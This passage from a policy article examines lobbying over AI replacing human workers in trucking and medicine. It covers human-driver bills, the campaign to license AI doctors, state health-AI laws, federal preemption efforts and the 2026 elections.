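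Test driving can't quickly show whether driverless heavy trucks are as safe as human-driven ones. The DMV's proposal would have made a company drive a heavy truck 500,000 miles in each phase of testing. Large US trucks are involved in somewhat fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than a hundredth of a fatal crash over 500,000 miles. A truck twice as dangerous as a human-driven one would very probably finish the phase without a fatal crash. Regulators therefore have to judge safety from minor crashes, near misses and simulations, which leaves plenty of room for lobbying.

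The argument over jobs is also imprecise. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, gives the union's figure as around 400,000 lost jobs, but Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives it as 200,000. Both look more like counts of everyone who might eventually be affected than forecasts for the next few years. Supporters of driverless trucks reply that firms already struggle to keep long-distance drivers, because the work takes them away from home for weeks.

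The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) adds that the union has adapted to new technology since its founding. This is true. The union, named after men who drove teams of horses, adapted to motor trucks. But trucks still needed drivers, so the union could adapt to them much more easily than it can to vehicles that need none of its members.

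A human-driver rule would protect drivers very well. A fleet would need a person in each moving truck, much as the therapy bans require a therapist in each session. Federal law also limits a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long break. If that limit applied to the person in the cab, the truck would have to stop when that person reached it, and the owner couldn't run it through the night. An AI system could still choose the routes, set the prices and hire the drivers.

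### The trucking companies leave the coalition

Trucking companies would save wages by using driverless trucks, so they have little reason to join drivers in defending a human-driver rule. Writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Magill (2026), in *Despite welcome reform, the war on America's truckers rages on*, accuses the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, of lobbying against drivers. Magill also criticizes Republicans, who support a crackdown on foreign drivers, for making way for driverless trucks. American drivers may therefore gain protection from immigrant competition while losing protection from software.

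The federal government supports the companies. In September 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new strategy for automated vehicles and promised to build them "at the speed of Trump" (Guthrie 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*).

In July 2025, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would go further. It would let highly automated trucks travel between states with nobody on board and would override state laws that require a person. If it became law, the Teamsters' bill would not protect drivers on those trips, even if a future California governor signed it. Fong's bill lapses if the current Congress does not pass it by early January, and he would then have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats.

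The act would also deal with an old rule that unintentionally requires a human. When a truck stops on the roadside, its driver has ten minutes to put warning triangles on the road, and a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Two developers, Aurora and Waymo, asked the federal trucking regulator to let them use flashing lights on the cab instead. It refused in December 2024, but in October 2025, under a new administration, it gave Aurora a temporary waiver, which required no change in the law.

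State rules vary. Texas has let vehicles drive without a person on board since 2017. In 2024 Kentucky required a human driver in the heaviest automated trucks, but only until July 31, 2026. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes a wary public as more states consider the question. That wariness gives the union allies who support the rules for safety reasons, but the union will struggle to keep them if the trucks turn out to have fewer crashes.

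### Who pays for the medical AI campaign

Truck drivers needed a new law to keep people in the cab, whereas licensing laws already reserve medical practice for human doctors. Companies that want AI to practise medicine therefore have to get the law changed.

The Cicero Institute leads the campaign in the states and wrote the model bill to license AI companies as health care providers. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded and funds the institute. He is also a main funder of Certuma, a startup that hopes to build the first independent AI physician approved by federal regulators, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026). The campaign he funds would help the whole industry, including Certuma. He may sincerely believe in the cause, but legislators who hear from the institute that doctors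 are protecting their incomes should also know about his investment.

The campaign has its Baptists too, and people who can't get a doctor's appointment attract at least as much sympathy as patients whom an AI might harm. Martin Varsavsky founded Certuma after waiting weeks to see a dermatologist. He notes that half of US counties have no practising cardiologist. Amy Gleason, who advises the US health secretary on AI, came to believe in the technology when ChatGPT suggested a different diagnosis for her daughter, who then qualified for a clinical trial.

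Federal officials are helping AI developers with money and advice. The administration plans to give more than $50 million in research awards to developers of conversational AI for heart disease. Supporters of the programme include Certuma and Doctronic, which runs the prescription renewal pilot in Utah. The cardiologist running the programme told The Washington Post that it would produce safety data for the eventual approval of AI doctors. Doctronic has raised $65 million in a year.

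Mario Aguilar reported for STAT on October 14, 2026 that lobbyists and trade groups were fighting to shape how states regulate medical AI. Nonalgorithmic cites his report when it states that these groups are already organizing campaigns across several states. ALEC, which promotes model laws among conservative legislators, could bring Cicero's idea to many statehouses at once. A draft becomes official ALEC policy only after task force members vote on it and ALEC's legislators give final approval.

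The AMA, state medical boards and consumer groups oppose them. They can cite a February study in *Nature Medicine* in which 1,200 volunteers posed as patients and asked chatbots about their symptoms. With the chatbots' help, the volunteers identified the right condition only 34% of the time. The models in the study are now badly out of date, but the volunteers struggled partly because they described their symptoms poorly, and a better model may not fully solve that.

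### What the legislatures did

Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) sorts the year's state bills on AI in health care by subject. When it was published, 29 of the bills had become law in 20 states, and a few more became law by the end of July.

| Subject | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 86 | 8 |
| AI in clinical care | 46 | 7 |
| Insurers' use of AI | 45 | 6 |
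| Liability for harm | About 20 | 0 |
| All health AI bills | Over 280 | 29 |

About one bill in ten passed, so a bill's failure is weak evidence of how strong its opponents were. The bills that passed are more informative. Colorado and Maine barred therapists from letting AI talk to clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions by itself. Colorado also barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI system, so an AI-run competitor loses insurance income as well as permission to provide therapy. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota barred insurers from denying coverage based on an AI's decision alone.

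None of the laws that Manatt describes lets an AI company practise medicine independently. Connecticut ordered officials to plan an AI sandbox, but the plan is not due until 2028. Delaware has barred AI from holding medical licences or calling itself a physician or nurse, according to Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*. But the state also hopes to earn fees from companies managed by AI. Its doctors and nurses can defend their titles, but no comparable profession depends on the rule that company directors must be human.

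The insurance laws have an unusually good coalition behind them, because patients and doctors both want insurers to pay for care. The AMA supports state limits on insurers' AI, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, would prefer what it calls a "consistent, national approach", PYMNTS reports. PYMNTS also notes that many of the bills require a human to sign off without saying how thorough the review must be. If a bill passes without that detail, insurers can still keep most of their savings from AI.

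### One law to override fifty

A company that has to lobby state by state may face 50 separate contests. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could settle them all at once. It already limits state insurance laws. A 1974 federal law generally bars states from regulating health plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, and those plans cover more than 60% of US workers with employer health insurance. So a state law that requires a doctor to review refusals of coverage can still leave most of those workers unprotected.

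In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. State officials from both parties objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. At the end of the year, supporters tried and failed to add a measure overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

The House version exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable systems without AI. It would probably have blocked the Illinois ban on AI therapy and California's law on insurance decisions, because they single out AI. An ordinary medical licensing law, which applies to anyone or anything without a licence, had a better chance of surviving. A new law specifically against AI may therefore give a profession protection that Congress can remove more easily than a general licensing law.

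On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for federal legislation, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on lawsuits and on persuading legislators.

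The order's one clear success was against Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI, which the order had named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, and a court paused enforcement three days later. In May the legislature replaced the law with a much narrower one. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun, since Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and a working group he appointed had already drafted the replacement. The Justice Department also relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which would be of little use against a rule that trucks must have a human driver.

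Elsewhere the order had little effect. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months later, states were regulating AI more than before. The Commerce Department was supposed to list excessively burdensome state laws by March 11, but had not published the list by the time of Manatt's report.

Preemption proposals have since become narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would override state laws on how developers build models and require developers to plan for catastrophic risks. The override would affect a state law on training a dangerous model, but probably not one on who may prescribe drugs.

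Proposals for single industries could do more harm to human-run organizations. The AMERICA DRIVES Act targets laws that require a person. AI health companies are lobbying federal officials for a national licence that would spare them from seeking approval in each state, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. An earlier bill from Representative David Schweikert would have let AI prescribe drugs if federal regulators approved it and the state authorized it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025). A national licence without the requirement for state authorization would take the decision away from every state medical board.

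### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the election and funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports one national set of AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

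*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, reports that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results show that $100 million was not enough to elect a Congress friendly to the industry. They are weak evidence that voters punished the industry, because a candidate funded by a group can win simply because the whole party had a good year.

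The new majority makes broad preemption less likely, at least without federal safeguards in return, but it will not necessarily protect licences. President Trump can veto a bill requiring human drivers, and Newsom, a Democrat, twice vetoed such a bill. Groups that worry about catastrophic risks might also accept preemption of state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on the most powerful models, since they have no particular reason to insist that a person renew prescriptions.

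### When lobbying keeps a rule

In most of these contests, the side that needed a new law lost. The Teamsters couldn't get a human-driver law past California's governor, Cicero couldn't get its bill through Idaho or Iowa, and the AI industry couldn't get its moratorium through the Senate. The outcomes in medicine and trucking differ so much partly because doctors, unlike drivers, started with a law in their favour. The therapy laws are an exception because therapists and worried parents both wanted them, and the largest AI companies had less reason to fight them, since people can still confide in a general chatbot.

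Protections have been easier to remove when an agency could act alone. Utah's AI office exempted Doctronic, California's DMV opened the roads to driverless trucks, and the federal trucking regulator waived the rule on warning triangles, each without a new vote on that decision. In October Utah added three more medical pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Agencies know more about the technology than most legislators do, so letting them decide is not necessarily bad. But opponents may learn of a decision only afterwards, as Utah's medical board did.

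AI companies can also organize the large, scattered groups that Olson thought would stay quiet. When New York's mayor tried to limit Uber's growth in 2015, the company used its app to show passengers how long they might have to wait, and the city backed down for three years. A company with a million patients could send each of them a message to forward to their state senator, at almost no cost. A household that would never travel to the capitol over $10 might well forward the message.

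A serious accident can have the opposite effect. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.
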